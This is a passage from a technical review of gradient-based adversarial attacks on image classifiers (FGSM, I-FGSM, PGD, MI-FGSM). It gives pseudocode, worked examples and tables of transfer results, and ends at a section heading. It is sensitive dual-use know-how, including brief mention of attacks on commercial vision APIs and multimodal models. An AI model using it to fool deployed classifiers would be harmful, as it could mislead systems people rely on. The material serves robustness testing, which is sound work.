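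Mathematical work supports a limited version of the linear view. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that one step along the gradient is enough to change the answer of a two-layer network with random weights. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the proof to fully connected networks with more layers. According to *Feature Averaging* (2024), the main insight of such proofs is that random networks are approximately linear and a typical input lies close to a decision boundary. The second condition matches what Tanay and Griffin's examples show. The proofs show that a single step can work for these reasons, but they don't establish why FGSM works on ImageNet, because trained image classifiers are very different from random networks.

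Results for robust networks are also more favourable. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) measured how much the gradient changed within limits of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs. It changed very little in random directions and more in adversarial ones. In their examples, the logits stayed close to the linear prediction all the way to the adversarial image. Staying close is a looser standard than a 10% tolerance, which probably explains some of the difference from Szymkowiak and colleagues' results.

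Why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples is still an open question, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) notes. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that changing one feature disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18 that superposition is at least one cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that, in artificial tasks, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of features became more alike. Because the tasks were artificial, this is limited evidence about photographs, but it fits the older idea that attacks transfer because models learn similar things.

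A researcher can run FGSM as a baseline without accepting the linear explanation, but should not cite a high FGSM success rate as proof that a network is linear.

### When a single step fails

The most common failure is overshooting. Suppose that moving t levels along the FGSM direction raises the loss by 0.3t − 0.015t². The gradient at the start is 0.3, so the linear estimate for a step of 16 is a rise of 4.8, but the actual rise is 0.96. A step of 10 would have raised the loss by 1.5, and a step of more than 20 would have lowered it below its starting value.

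Kurakin and colleagues found a small effect of this kind on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They attacked an ordinary Inception v3 network with one step towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. The network's accuracy was 27.2% at a limit of 8 and 29.5% at 16, so doubling the limit made the white-box attack slightly weaker.

FGSM is particularly prone to overshooting because it moves almost every pixel by the full amount. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that, among perturbations with the same L∞ norm, the linear approximation is more accurate for those with a smaller L2 norm. FGSM's perturbation has nearly the largest L2 norm that the L∞ limit allows.

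To check for overshooting, a researcher can measure the surrogate's loss at several points along the same line, such as 4, 8, 12 and 16. Each point needs another forward pass but no new gradient. If the loss peaks before 16, the white-box success rate at 16 understates how vulnerable the surrogate is. An early peak is not a good reason to shorten the step in a transfer test, because FGSM's success on the victim kept rising with ε in Dong and colleagues' experiment.

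FGSM can also fail because the gradient is too small. When a network gives the true label a probability very close to 1, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, and rounding errors can change or erase some of the gradient's signs. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found that white-box FGSM tended to fail on such images. In its test on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels, the perturbation limit was 8/255. White-box FGSM reduced the network's accuracy to 14.04%, while FGSM images made on a separately trained surrogate reduced it to 13.22%. The gap is small, but when a black-box attack beats the same attack in white-box form, it suggests gradient masking, in which a model is still vulnerable but its gradients are a poor guide for finding adversarial examples.

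A single step is a very poor targeted attack. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that targeted FGSM produced the chosen label for 21.5% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and only 1.2% of ImageNet images at ε = 0.05. The other attacks in the comparison all took several steps and succeeded every time. These were white-box tests, so FGSM would leave very few successful targeted examples to transfer to other models.

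FGSM is a more useful baseline for untargeted attacks. In some tests it transfers better than plain I-FGSM, even though it fools the surrogate less often.

### Which label to use

Standard FGSM increases the loss on the true label. A common variant instead uses the label that the surrogate predicts for the unaltered image. The two attacks are identical when the surrogate classifies the image correctly, so a study that keeps only such images does not have to choose between them.

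The choice between the true label and the predicted label matters when the surrogate misclassifies the image. If it classifies a wolf as a husky, attacking the true label pushes the image further from "wolf", while attacking the predicted label pushes it away from "husky" and may restore the correct answer. The true label is therefore better for causing errors, provided the attacker knows it.

Another variant picks the label that the surrogate considers least likely, y_LL, and moves towards it:

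x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y_LL))

The sign is minus because the attack now lowers the loss for the chosen label. Code that switches the label but keeps the plus sign will push the image away from a label to which the surrogate already assigned a low probability. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, any wrong answer counted as a success. The least-likely version caused errors on 69 to 73% of images for perturbation limits from 2 to 16, slightly more than the 63 to 69% they report for FGSM. The 69 to 73% range includes images that the network misclassified before the attack.

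### Label leaking

The true label can make FGSM misleading when the model under test has trained on FGSM examples. Kurakin and colleagues trained one Inception v3 network on FGSM images and another on images from the one-step least-likely attack. They then tested each network on the kind of attack it had trained on:

| Attack used for training and testing | Unaltered images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
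|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The first network was more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, by 10.4 percentage points at ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues call the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and a single step changes the image so simply and predictably that the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not.

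Label leaking disappeared with attacks that did not need the true label or that took many steps, presumably because the resulting patterns are harder to predict. Leaking can also be too small to notice, so lower accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones does not rule it out. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network leaked no more than 79 labels in a test set of 10,000 images, and for most perturbation limits its error rate was still higher on attacked images than on clean ones.

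Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the predicted one when testing robustness, so that the attack doesn't reveal the true label of images the model misclassifies. The perturbation stays the same for images the model classifies correctly, so a model that has learned to infer the label from the perturbation could still score close to its clean accuracy. The version of FGSM that targets the least likely class is a safer single-step test for a model that may have trained on FGSM examples, and a multi-step attack should accompany it.

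## Running the multi-step attacks (I-FGSM and PGD)

I-FGSM reduces FGSM's overshooting by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient before each one. With ten steps of 1.6 levels, it follows each gradient for a tenth of the distance that FGSM does, but it needs ten times as much computation.

With pixel values from 0 to 255, the procedure is:

```
x_adv = x                                       # I-FGSM: start at the original
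# x_adv = clip(x + uniform(-ε, ε), 0, 255)      # PGD: start at a random point

repeat T times:
    g     = gradient of L(f(x_adv), y) with respect to x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + α · sign(g)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - ε, x + ε)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 255)
```

The first clip inside the loop is the projection, which replaces an image outside the limit with the closest image inside it. Under an L∞ limit, this means clipping each pixel separately to within ε of its value in the original image x. If the program clips around the previous step's image instead, the perturbation can grow past ε. As with FGSM, a targeted version uses the chosen label and a minus sign.

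Each step has to use the gradient at the current image, x_adv. The formula printed in Mądry and colleagues' paper incorrectly has x inside the gradient. Code that follows it literally repeats the FGSM direction at every step, so ten steps of 1.6 give exactly the FGSM image. A quick test for this error is to check that the program reproduces the FGSM image when T = 1 and α = ε, and gives a different image when T = 10 and α = ε/10.

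### One update, several names

I-FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM) are the same attack. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) calls the same kind of update the "vanilla transfer attack".

Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues used it, differs from I-FGSM only in starting from a random point within the limit. In their report on the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues call the name "somewhat confusing" because it already belonged to a much more general optimisation method, and because I-FGSM projects its images in the same way, so the name doesn't describe the difference between the two attacks. The general method normally steps along the gradient itself, but Mądry and colleagues used the sign because it made the step size easier to choose.

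Papers still use the name "PGD" differently. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, lists I-FGSM and PGD separately and gives PGD an extra setting for the size of the random start. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020), PGD adds randomness at every step. Only the start separates PGD from I-FGSM, so a paper that reports "PGD" without describing the start omits the difference between the two attacks.

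### How the step size, number of steps and start interact

For the transfer experiments in "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 20 steps at a limit of 16, 10 at a limit of 8 and 5 at a limit of 4. The steps can move a pixel value by at most αT in total. At a limit of 16, this is 20 levels with their settings and 16 with the usual ten steps of 1.6.

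With α = ε/T and no random start, the perturbation never exceeds the limit, because even T steps in the same direction only just reach it. If seven of the ten steps are positive and three are negative, a pixel ends up 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 above its original value, whereas FGSM would move it by the full 16. A missing or faulty projection therefore has no effect at this setting, and the bug may surface only when someone changes α.

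Twenty steps of 1 add up to slightly more than the limit of 16. A pixel with 14 positive and 6 negative steps ends at 8. With 18 positive and 2 negative steps, the result depends on their order. The pixel ends at 16 if the negative steps come first, but at 14 if they come last, because the projection has already discarded two of the positive steps.

A random start requires a larger α or T. A pixel that starts at −16 and takes ten positive steps of 1.6 only returns to its original value, 0. Averaged over all possible starting points, a pixel whose gradient is always positive ends at 12, compared with 16 if it had started from the original image. Turning I-FGSM into PGD by adding a random start, without changing α or T, therefore makes the perturbation smaller on average.

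| Setting at a limit of 16 | Furthest travel (αT) | Highest change reachable from a start of −16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 steps of 1 | 20 | +4 |
| 10 steps of 1.6 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 steps of 2.4 | 24 | +8 |
| 20 steps of 2.4 | 48 | +16 |

The last two rows follow Dong, Fu and colleagues. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* uses α = 0.15ε in most experiments, with 10 steps for transfer attacks and 20 for white-box attacks. A pixel can cross the whole permitted range only if αT is at least 2ε.

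A white-box attack can succeed even if its steps are too small to move a pixel across the whole allowed range. On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2, so a pixel starting at −8 could get no higher than 6. PGD still cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 1.2%, compared with 27.5% for FGSM. Increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 only lowered accuracy to 0.8%.

### What 100,000 random starts found

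An attack that increases the loss step by step may stop at a local maximum when a much higher one exists within the limit. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the limit for each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

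The runs ended at different images. Their end points were about as far apart as random points within the limit would be, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss seems to have many separate peaks of about the same height.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input will find significantly higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. This is a good reason to use PGD for white-box testing. But the evidence comes from a handful of small images, and they acknowledged that it does not rule out isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely reach.

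The conjecture is about the loss of the network under attack, so it doesn't predict transfer. Two perturbations at right angles can raise the surrogate's loss equally but affect a victim very differently. Suppose the surrogate's loss is the sum of a part that the victim shares and a part specific to the surrogate. FGSM might raise the shared part by 3 and the specific part by 1, while I-FGSM raises them by 2 and 8. I-FGSM is then much the stronger white-box attack, since it raises the surrogate's loss by 10 rather than 4. But it raises the victim's loss by only 2, compared with 3 for FGSM.

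### Kurakin's transfer experiment

Kurakin and colleagues made the first large comparison of single-step and multi-step transfer on ImageNet. They used four networks. A and B were Inception v3 models trained separately, C was an Inception v3 with ELU activations instead of ReLU, and D was the larger Inception v4. For each attack and surrogate, they made adversarial examples from 1,000 random test images at a perturbation limit of 16 and tested them on all four networks.

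The transfer rates were as follows, with FGSM first and I-FGSM second in each cell:

| Surrogate | Victim A | Victim B | Victim C | Victim D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | – | 56% / 46% | 58% / 45% | 47% / 33% |
| B | 58% / 41% | – | 59% / 40% | 51% / 30% |
| C | 56% / 44% | 58% / 44% | – | 52% / 32% |
| D | 50% / 35% | 54% / 39% | 52% / 37% | – |

The error rates over all 1,000 images were much closer. The diagonal gives the white-box results:

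| Surrogate | Victim A | Victim B | Victim C | Victim D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 65% / 78% | 52% / 51% | 53% / 50% | 45% / 42% |
| B | 52% / 50% | 66% / 79% | 54% / 51% | 48% / 43% |
| C | 53% / 47% | 55% / 46% | 70% / 74% | 50% / 40% |
| D | 47% / 43% | 51% / 46% | 49% / 45% | 62% / 73% |

FGSM did better on both measures for all twelve pairs of different networks. Its average lead was 15.4 percentage points in transfer rate but only 4.6 in error rate.

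A rough count for the pair A to B shows how much of the gap in transfer rates comes from I-FGSM's larger denominator. Excluding the roughly 22% of images that Inception v3 misclassifies unaltered, FGSM fooled A on about 430 images and I-FGSM on about 560. Of these, about 240 transferred to B for FGSM (56% of 430) and about 260 for I-FGSM (46% of 560), so I-FGSM may have produced slightly more examples that fooled both networks. B's mistakes on unaltered images and the images that fooled B alone bring its total error rate to 52% under FGSM and 51% under I-FGSM.

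With 1,000 images, each of these error rates has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the one-point gap from A to B is not evidence of a real difference by itself. The consistent direction across twelve pairs is better evidence, although the pairs are not independent.

On the victims, FGSM was somewhat better than I-FGSM by top-1 error and much better by top-5 error, which counts an image as misclassified only if the true label is missing from the network's five most likely labels. From A to B, the top-5 error rate over all images was 28% for FGSM and 17% for I-FGSM. Averaged over the twelve pairs, the rates were 25.9% and 16.6%.

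Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step methods were best for black-box attacks. Their tables support this for four closely related Inception networks, though the margin depends heavily on the measure used.

### Whether single steps transfer better in general

Other experiments contradict this. Mądry and colleagues made FGSM and PGD examples on a simple and a wide version of a ResNet, both trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and tested them on separately trained networks of both types. PGD transferred far better than FGSM in all four combinations of source and target. When both networks were simple, the target's accuracy was 32.9% under FGSM and 6.6% under PGD. When the source was simple and the target was wide, it was 34.9% under FGSM and 10.9% under PGD.

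Oddly, PGD examples cut the accuracy of a separately trained wide network to 0.0%, while white-box PGD with the same number of steps left a wide network at 4.1%. A transfer attack should rarely beat its own white-box version, so the exact sizes of these gaps deserve some caution. However, the gaps are large enough that their direction is hard to doubt.

ImageNet results are mixed even at a limit of 16. Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, repeat the claim that I-FGSM transfers less well than FGSM, but their own tables mostly contradict it. They used the competition's 1,000 development images and reported the victims' accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer. The averages below cover four ordinarily trained victims for each surrogate:

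| Surrogate | FGSM | I-FGSM | Victims on which I-FGSM did better |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16 | 40.9% | 25.3% | 4 of 4 |
| Inception v3 | 66.6% | 70.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 69.2% | 50.6% | 4 of 4 |
| ResNet v2 | 56.3% | 56.0% | 3 of 4 |

I-FGSM did better than FGSM on 13 of the 16 pairs. FGSM had the lower average only with Inception v3 as the surrogate, the architecture that Kurakin and colleagues used most.

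A larger and more recent test suggests the opposite. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) attacked 10,000 ImageNet images at a limit of 16, also with VGG-16 as the surrogate. They varied T from 1 to 20, with α = ε/T by default. I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM and got worse with more steps. Its average success rate was 36.1% at the usual ten steps and 51.6% at the best setting they found. An earlier comparison of 18 ImageNet models, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), also found that fewer I-FGSM steps usually gave better transfer.

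Part of the disagreement may come from the step size. Zhang and colleagues' default steps add up to exactly the limit, so a pixel whose gradient changes sign along the way ends short of it. Mądry and colleagues' seven steps of 2 add up to 1.75 times the limit, and PGD was clearly the stronger attack in their study. The studies also differ in their images, networks and software, so the comparison is only suggestive. For a robustness study, it is safer to run both FGSM and I-FGSM than to assume that either is the stronger transfer attack.

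### Overfitting to the surrogate

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks transfer less well because they overfit to the surrogate's parameters, but they did not test this explanation. The idea is that early steps mostly exploit features that many networks share, while later steps increasingly exploit quirks of the surrogate.

Single-step and multi-step attacks produce different perturbations. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, measured the cosine similarity between the two on an ordinary Inception v3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The average was only 0.13, so the later steps of an iterative attack do much more than refine the first one.

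If α shrinks as T grows, however, a fall in transfer may come from smaller perturbations rather than overfitting. One step of 16 moves every pixel by the full limit, but over twenty steps of 0.8, a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign may hardly move. The smaller perturbation would transfer less well even if its direction were just as good. Researchers can separate the two causes by recording the average absolute change per pixel at each T, or by holding α fixed while increasing T. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) used steps of ε/10 at a limit of 4/255 and chose 50 steps based on separate validation images, which suggests that a long run need not hurt transfer when the step size stays the same.

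Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting by giving more weight to gradients near the original image. They tested four schedules with large early steps and small later ones. At ten steps, these schedules gave I-FGSM success rates of 35.7% to 38.4%, compared with 36.1% for equal steps. The small improvement suggests that the later gradients are not the main problem.

Changing the surrogate during the attack helped more. Gubri and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a ResNet-50 at each I-FGSM step, so that no two gradients came from the same network. Success rose by between 1.1 and 20.8 percentage points, depending on the victim and the norm. Adding noise to the gradients instead gave no improvement on any of the eight victims at any noise level they tried. These results are better evidence for overfitting, because the attack took the same number of steps of the same size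 and differed only in how closely it followed one set of weights.

Recent work finds similar behaviour in other settings. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports that I-FGSM transferred less well between audio-visual models as the number of steps rose. Momentum reduced the problem, but performance still fell with enough steps. On image classifiers, *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that MI-FGSM and two other attacks that accumulate gradients did not benefit from more steps. The paper attributes poor transfer partly to differences between the surrogate and the victim, and its method adds surrogates as the attack continues. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues also list better surrogate training as a way to reduce overfitting to one architecture.

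More steps can still help when the objective is harder. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a targeted attack on six commercial multimodal models succeeded 69.5% of the time after 100 steps and 85.5% after 300. At 400 and 500 steps, the rates were 82.5% and 84.5%. With only 100 image pairs per model, the differences from 300 steps onward are too small to show overfitting and look more like a plateau. The attack matches image features and is much more elaborate than I-FGSM, so for the baselines the result shows only that the ten-step default for untargeted attacks can't be relied on for targeted ones.

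### Whether a random start helps transfer

Randomness often helps white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues proposed a single-step attack that makes a small random move and then takes an FGSM step within the same overall limit. In Mądry and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this version cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 19.6%, compared with 27.5% for plain FGSM. The random move takes the attack away from the area right around the original image, where the gradient can be misleading.

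The same change made transfer worse in Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, which used a limit of 16/256. One likely reason is that the random move uses up part of the limit without pushing the image in a useful direction. A better gradient can make up for this loss on the surrogate, but it may not help against the victim.

There is less evidence for multi-step attacks. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* found that PGD worked slightly better than I-FGSM, reducing average victim accuracy to 29.82% rather than 31.26%. But that version of PGD added randomness at every step, the surrogates were auto-encoders (networks trained to reconstruct images), and a second attack stage followed both methods. The perturbation limit was also 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, or about 25 out of 255.

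Zhang and colleagues got a much larger gain by starting the adversarial image from the original but taking its gradients from a second copy, which started from random noise and made its own I-FGSM steps. I-FGSM's success rate rose from 36.1% to 48.9% with one such copy and to 62.3% when they averaged the gradients of several. This method needs extra gradients at every step, so it is a different attack from PGD, and its success does not show that moving the starting point alone would help.

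None of these experiments isolates the effect of one random start on a ten-step attack at a limit of 16. I-FGSM from the original image is therefore the better default transfer baseline, with ten steps of 1.6 for comparison with published results. A study that also includes PGD should run both attacks with the same α and T, choose them so that αT is at least 32 (for example, ten steps of 3.2), and average the results over several random seeds.

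## Adding momentum (MI-FGSM)

I-FGSM uses only the latest gradient at each step, so a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth and may end close to where it started. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) keeps a running sum of the gradients and steps along the sign of that sum. This takes almost no extra time or memory. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* reports 20.7 seconds for ten steps of I-FGSM on a ResNet-34 and 20.9 seconds for MI-FGSM, with memory use within a megabyte of each other.

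### The algorithm

With pixel values from 0 to 255, the procedure is:

```
x_adv = x
m     = 0                              # running sum, one entry per pixel value

repeat T times:
    g     = gradient of L(f(x_adv), y) with respect to x_adv
    g     = g / sum(|g|)               # L1 norm, separately for each image
    m     = μ · m + g
    x_adv = x_adv + α · sign(m)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - ε, x + ε)
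    x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 255)
```

The usual settings are ε = 16, T = 10, α = 1.6 and μ = 1. (The formula for the targeted version in Dong and colleagues' paper has the loss itself in the numerator where its gradient belongs.)

Momentum comes from Polyak's 1964 heavy-ball method. When networks are trained with it, the steps get longer if successive gradients agree. MI-FGSM, however, takes the sign of the running sum of gradients, so each step moves a pixel by α and momentum affects only the direction.

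Dividing by the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values, makes the absolute values in each gradient add up to 1. In MI-FGSM, this stops one step's gradient from dominating the sum. It would make no difference to I-FGSM, which uses only the signs. Dong and colleagues added the normalisation because they noticed that the gradient's scale varied between steps. One cause is the cross-entropy loss. If the network gives the true label a probability p, the absolute gradients with respect to the logits add up to 2(1 − p). When an attack lowers p from 0.999 to 0.1, that total grows from 0.002 to 1.8. Without normalisation, the later gradient could count 900 times as much as the first.

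Dong and colleagues say that any norm would work. Dividing the gradient by its mean absolute value instead of the sum of its absolute values gives exactly the same attack, because it multiplies the running sum by a constant.

Two bugs are easy to make when normalizing the gradient. The first is computing one norm for a whole batch, which makes each image's perturbation depend on the other images. An image should give the same result, apart from rounding, whether it is attacked alone or in a batch. The second occurs when a very confident surrogate returns a gradient of exactly zero. Dividing by its norm produces invalid values that stay in the running sum, so the code should add a tiny constant to the norm. Setting μ = 0 should reproduce I-FGSM, which is another useful check.

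The decay factor μ sets the weight of earlier gradients. Write ĝ₁, ĝ₂ and so on for the normalised gradients. After t steps, the running sum is

m = ĝₜ + μĝₜ₋₁ + μ²ĝₜ₋₂ + … + μᵗ⁻¹ĝ₁

With μ = 1, every gradient has a weight of 1. With μ = 0.5, the first gradient's weight falls to only 0.002 by the tenth step. With μ = 2, its weight grows to 512 by then, while the other nine weights add up to 511. A pixel whose gradients are all about the same size would then keep moving in the direction of the first one, as it does in FGSM. Raising μ therefore takes the attack from I-FGSM at μ = 0 to an equal weighting of all the gradients at μ = 1, and then towards FGSM.

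### One pixel through four steps

Suppose that a pixel's normalised gradients over four steps are +3, −1, −1 and +2, in multiples of the average absolute gradient. With α = 1.6 and μ = 1, its change from the original value is:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normalised gradient | +3 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Change under I-FGSM | +1.6 | 0 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Running sum | +3 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
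| Change under MI-FGSM | +1.6 | +3.2 | +4.8 | +6.4 |

I-FGSM uses only the signs of the four gradients. Two are positive and two are negative, so the steps cancel and the pixel ends where it began. MI-FGSM also takes the gradients' sizes into account. The two negative gradients are too small to cancel the first, so the sum stays positive and the pixel moves up each time. With μ = 0.5, the third sum would be negative and the pixel would end at +3.2. In a real attack, the two methods would get different gradients from the third step on, because their images would differ after the second.

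Momentum can also keep a pixel moving the wrong way. Suppose the first gradient is +5 and the next nine are all −1. I-FGSM moves the pixel up once and down nine times, ending at −12.8. MI-FGSM moves it up for five steps to +8 and leaves it there on the sixth, when the accumulated gradients sum to zero. It then moves the pixel down for four steps to +1.6, which is still above its original value.

This hurts the attack on the surrogate, but it could help on the victim if the first gradient, unlike later ones, reflects something that both networks share. But the first few gradients may also be poor guides. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) argues that the running sum has not settled in the first few steps and gives inaccurate directions. It proposes taking a few large preliminary steps to build up the sum. This method averaged 44.7%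 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM.

### The original experiment

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one from each category. They used ε = 16, ten steps and μ = 1. All seven networks in the study classified every original image correctly, so no ordinary mistakes count as successes. Four of the networks had ordinary training and served as both surrogates and victims. The table gives their success rates in the order FGSM / I-FGSM / MI-FGSM, leaving out the white-box results:

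| Surrogate | Victim: Inception v3 | Victim: Inception v4 | Victim: Inception-ResNet v2 | Victim: ResNet-152 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inception v3 | – | 28.2 / 22.8 / 48.8 | 26.2 / 19.9 / 48.0 | 25.3 / 16.2 / 35.6 |
| Inception v4 | 32.7 / 35.8 / 65.6 | – | 26.6 / 24.7 / 54.9 | 27.2 / 19.3 / 46.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 32.6 / 37.8 / 69.8 | 28.1 / 20.8 / 62.1 | – | 25.8 / 22.8 / 50.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.0 / 26.7 / 53.6 | 28.2 / 22.7 / 48.9 | 27.5 / 21.2 / 44.7 | – |

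MI-FGSM had the highest success rate on all twelve pairs, averaging 52.4%, compared with 28.6% for FGSM and 24.2% for I-FGSM. It more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate on ten of them. The exceptions were the attacks on Inception v3 from Inception v4 and from Inception-ResNet v2, which were also the only two pairs where I-FGSM beat FGSM. The other three victim models were adversarially trained, and all three methods did much worse on them.

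On the surrogates, both multi-step attacks succeeded at least 98.5% of the time, while FGSM succeeded 55.3% to 72.9% of the time. Adding momentum therefore barely weakened the attack in the white-box setting. Because both multi-step attacks fooled the surrogate on nearly every image, each attack's success rate and transfer rate are almost the same, so the choice of measure cannot explain the gap between the two attacks.

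MI-FGSM's lead over FGSM is smaller on more varied victim models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rates in Wang and colleagues' results average 28.5% for FGSM, 19.6% for I-FGSM and 34.3% for MI-FGSM over the seven other ordinarily trained networks. MI-FGSM's lead over FGSM is 5.8 points, compared with 23.8 in the older experiment. On VGG-16 it is only 3.3 points. The three attacks still rank in the same order, but momentum may not double the success rate on a new set of models.

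### Changing the decay factor and the number of steps

To choose μ, Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. On each of the three normally trained victims, the success rate rose to a single peak near μ = 1 and then fell. We would expect this if weighting the gradients equally (μ = 1) transfers better than either extreme, I-FGSM (μ = 0) or something close to FGSM (large μ). They tuned μ on the same victims they report in the main table, which breaks the strict rule for transfer attacks, but the gains are far too large for this to explain them.

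Dong and colleagues also varied the number of steps, T, from 1 to 10 at the same limit. With one step, all three attacks are identical. As T increased, I-FGSM gradually did worse on the victims, while MI-FGSM's success stayed high. They took this as evidence that I-FGSM overfits to the surrogate and that momentum reduces the overfitting. However, their algorithm shrinks α as T grows, so I-FGSM's decline may come partly from smaller perturbations, a problem that momentum also reduces.

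Dong and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity of successive updates on Inception v3, averaged over the 1,000 images. It was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM, and they concluded that momentum makes the update directions more stable.

### Steadier directions

The updates are more stable partly because, with μ = 1, two successive running sums share every gradient except the latest. They would be similar even if the gradients carried no information. If each gradient were independent Gaussian noise, I-FGSM's successive steps would have an average similarity of 0, while MI-FGSM's would have 0.5 between the first two steps and about 0.8 between the last two of ten. The measurement confirms that momentum stabilizes the updates, as its formula implies, but it doesn't show that the steadier direction transfers better.

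Momentum could plausibly improve transfer. If part of each gradient points in a direction that the victim shares, and the rest varies from step to step, adding the gradients strengthens the shared part and partly cancels the rest. Averaging ten gradients with independent errors reduces the typical error by a factor of about 3.2. However, the gradients along one attack path come from the same network at nearby images, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Any error specific to the surrogate that recurs at every step would accumulate along with the shared part.

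### Larger perturbations

The larger L2 norm of MI-FGSM's perturbations is the best-supported explanation for much of the gap between I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, though Dong and colleagues mention it only briefly.

The L2 norm depends on the size of the image, so the root-mean-square (RMS) change per pixel value, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values, is easier to use. If each value can change by at most 16, the RMS change can't exceed 16 either. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reports an RMS change of around 7 for PGD and around 12 for its momentum version. The RMS change for FGSM is at or near the maximum.

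Random gradients would produce a similar difference. If a pixel's ten gradients were independent random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative, I-FGSM's steps would form a random walk with an RMS change of 1.6 × √10, or 5.1. In MI-FGSM, the running sum is the random walk, which tends to stay on one side of zero for long stretches. A standard result then gives an RMS change of 1.6 × √(10 × 11 / 2), or 11.9. The close match to the measured 12 is probably partly luck, but the calculation shows that momentum would make perturbations much larger even if it did not affect the quality of their direction.

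By a rough estimate, perturbation size accounts for about three-quarters of MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM in Dong and colleagues' test from Inception v3 to ResNet-152. At a limit of 16, MI-FGSM scored 35.6% and I-FGSM 16.2%, a gap of 19.4 points. MI-FGSM would have an RMS change of 7 at a limit of about 9.3. Success rose roughly linearly with the limit, and if it also rose in proportion to the limit, MI-FGSM would score about 20.8% at 9.3. The fraction is only a guide because the RMS figures come from other experiments.

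Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM makes larger perturbations than MI-FGSM but transferred less well on all twelve of Dong and colleagues' pairs. A plausible account is that FGSM moves pixels a long way using a single gradient, I-FGSM uses ten gradients but many of its steps cancel out, and MI-FGSM uses ten gradients and still moves most pixels a long way.

Results on commercial services also suggest that L2 size matters. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested several attacks, though not MI-FGSM, on image classifiers from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. The misclassification rate had a correlation above 0.8 with the perturbation's L2 norm, but at most 0.41 with its L∞ norm. The researchers then made perturbations without gradients. They changed each pixel value at random by +0.1 or −0.1 on the 0–1 scale, with up to 1,000 attempts to fool the surrogate. The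 services misclassified 16.5% to 39.1% of the resulting images. These figures don't show what random noise would do in a standard test, because the perturbations were selected using the surrogate and the limit was about 25 out of 255, well above the usual 16.

### Separating size from direction

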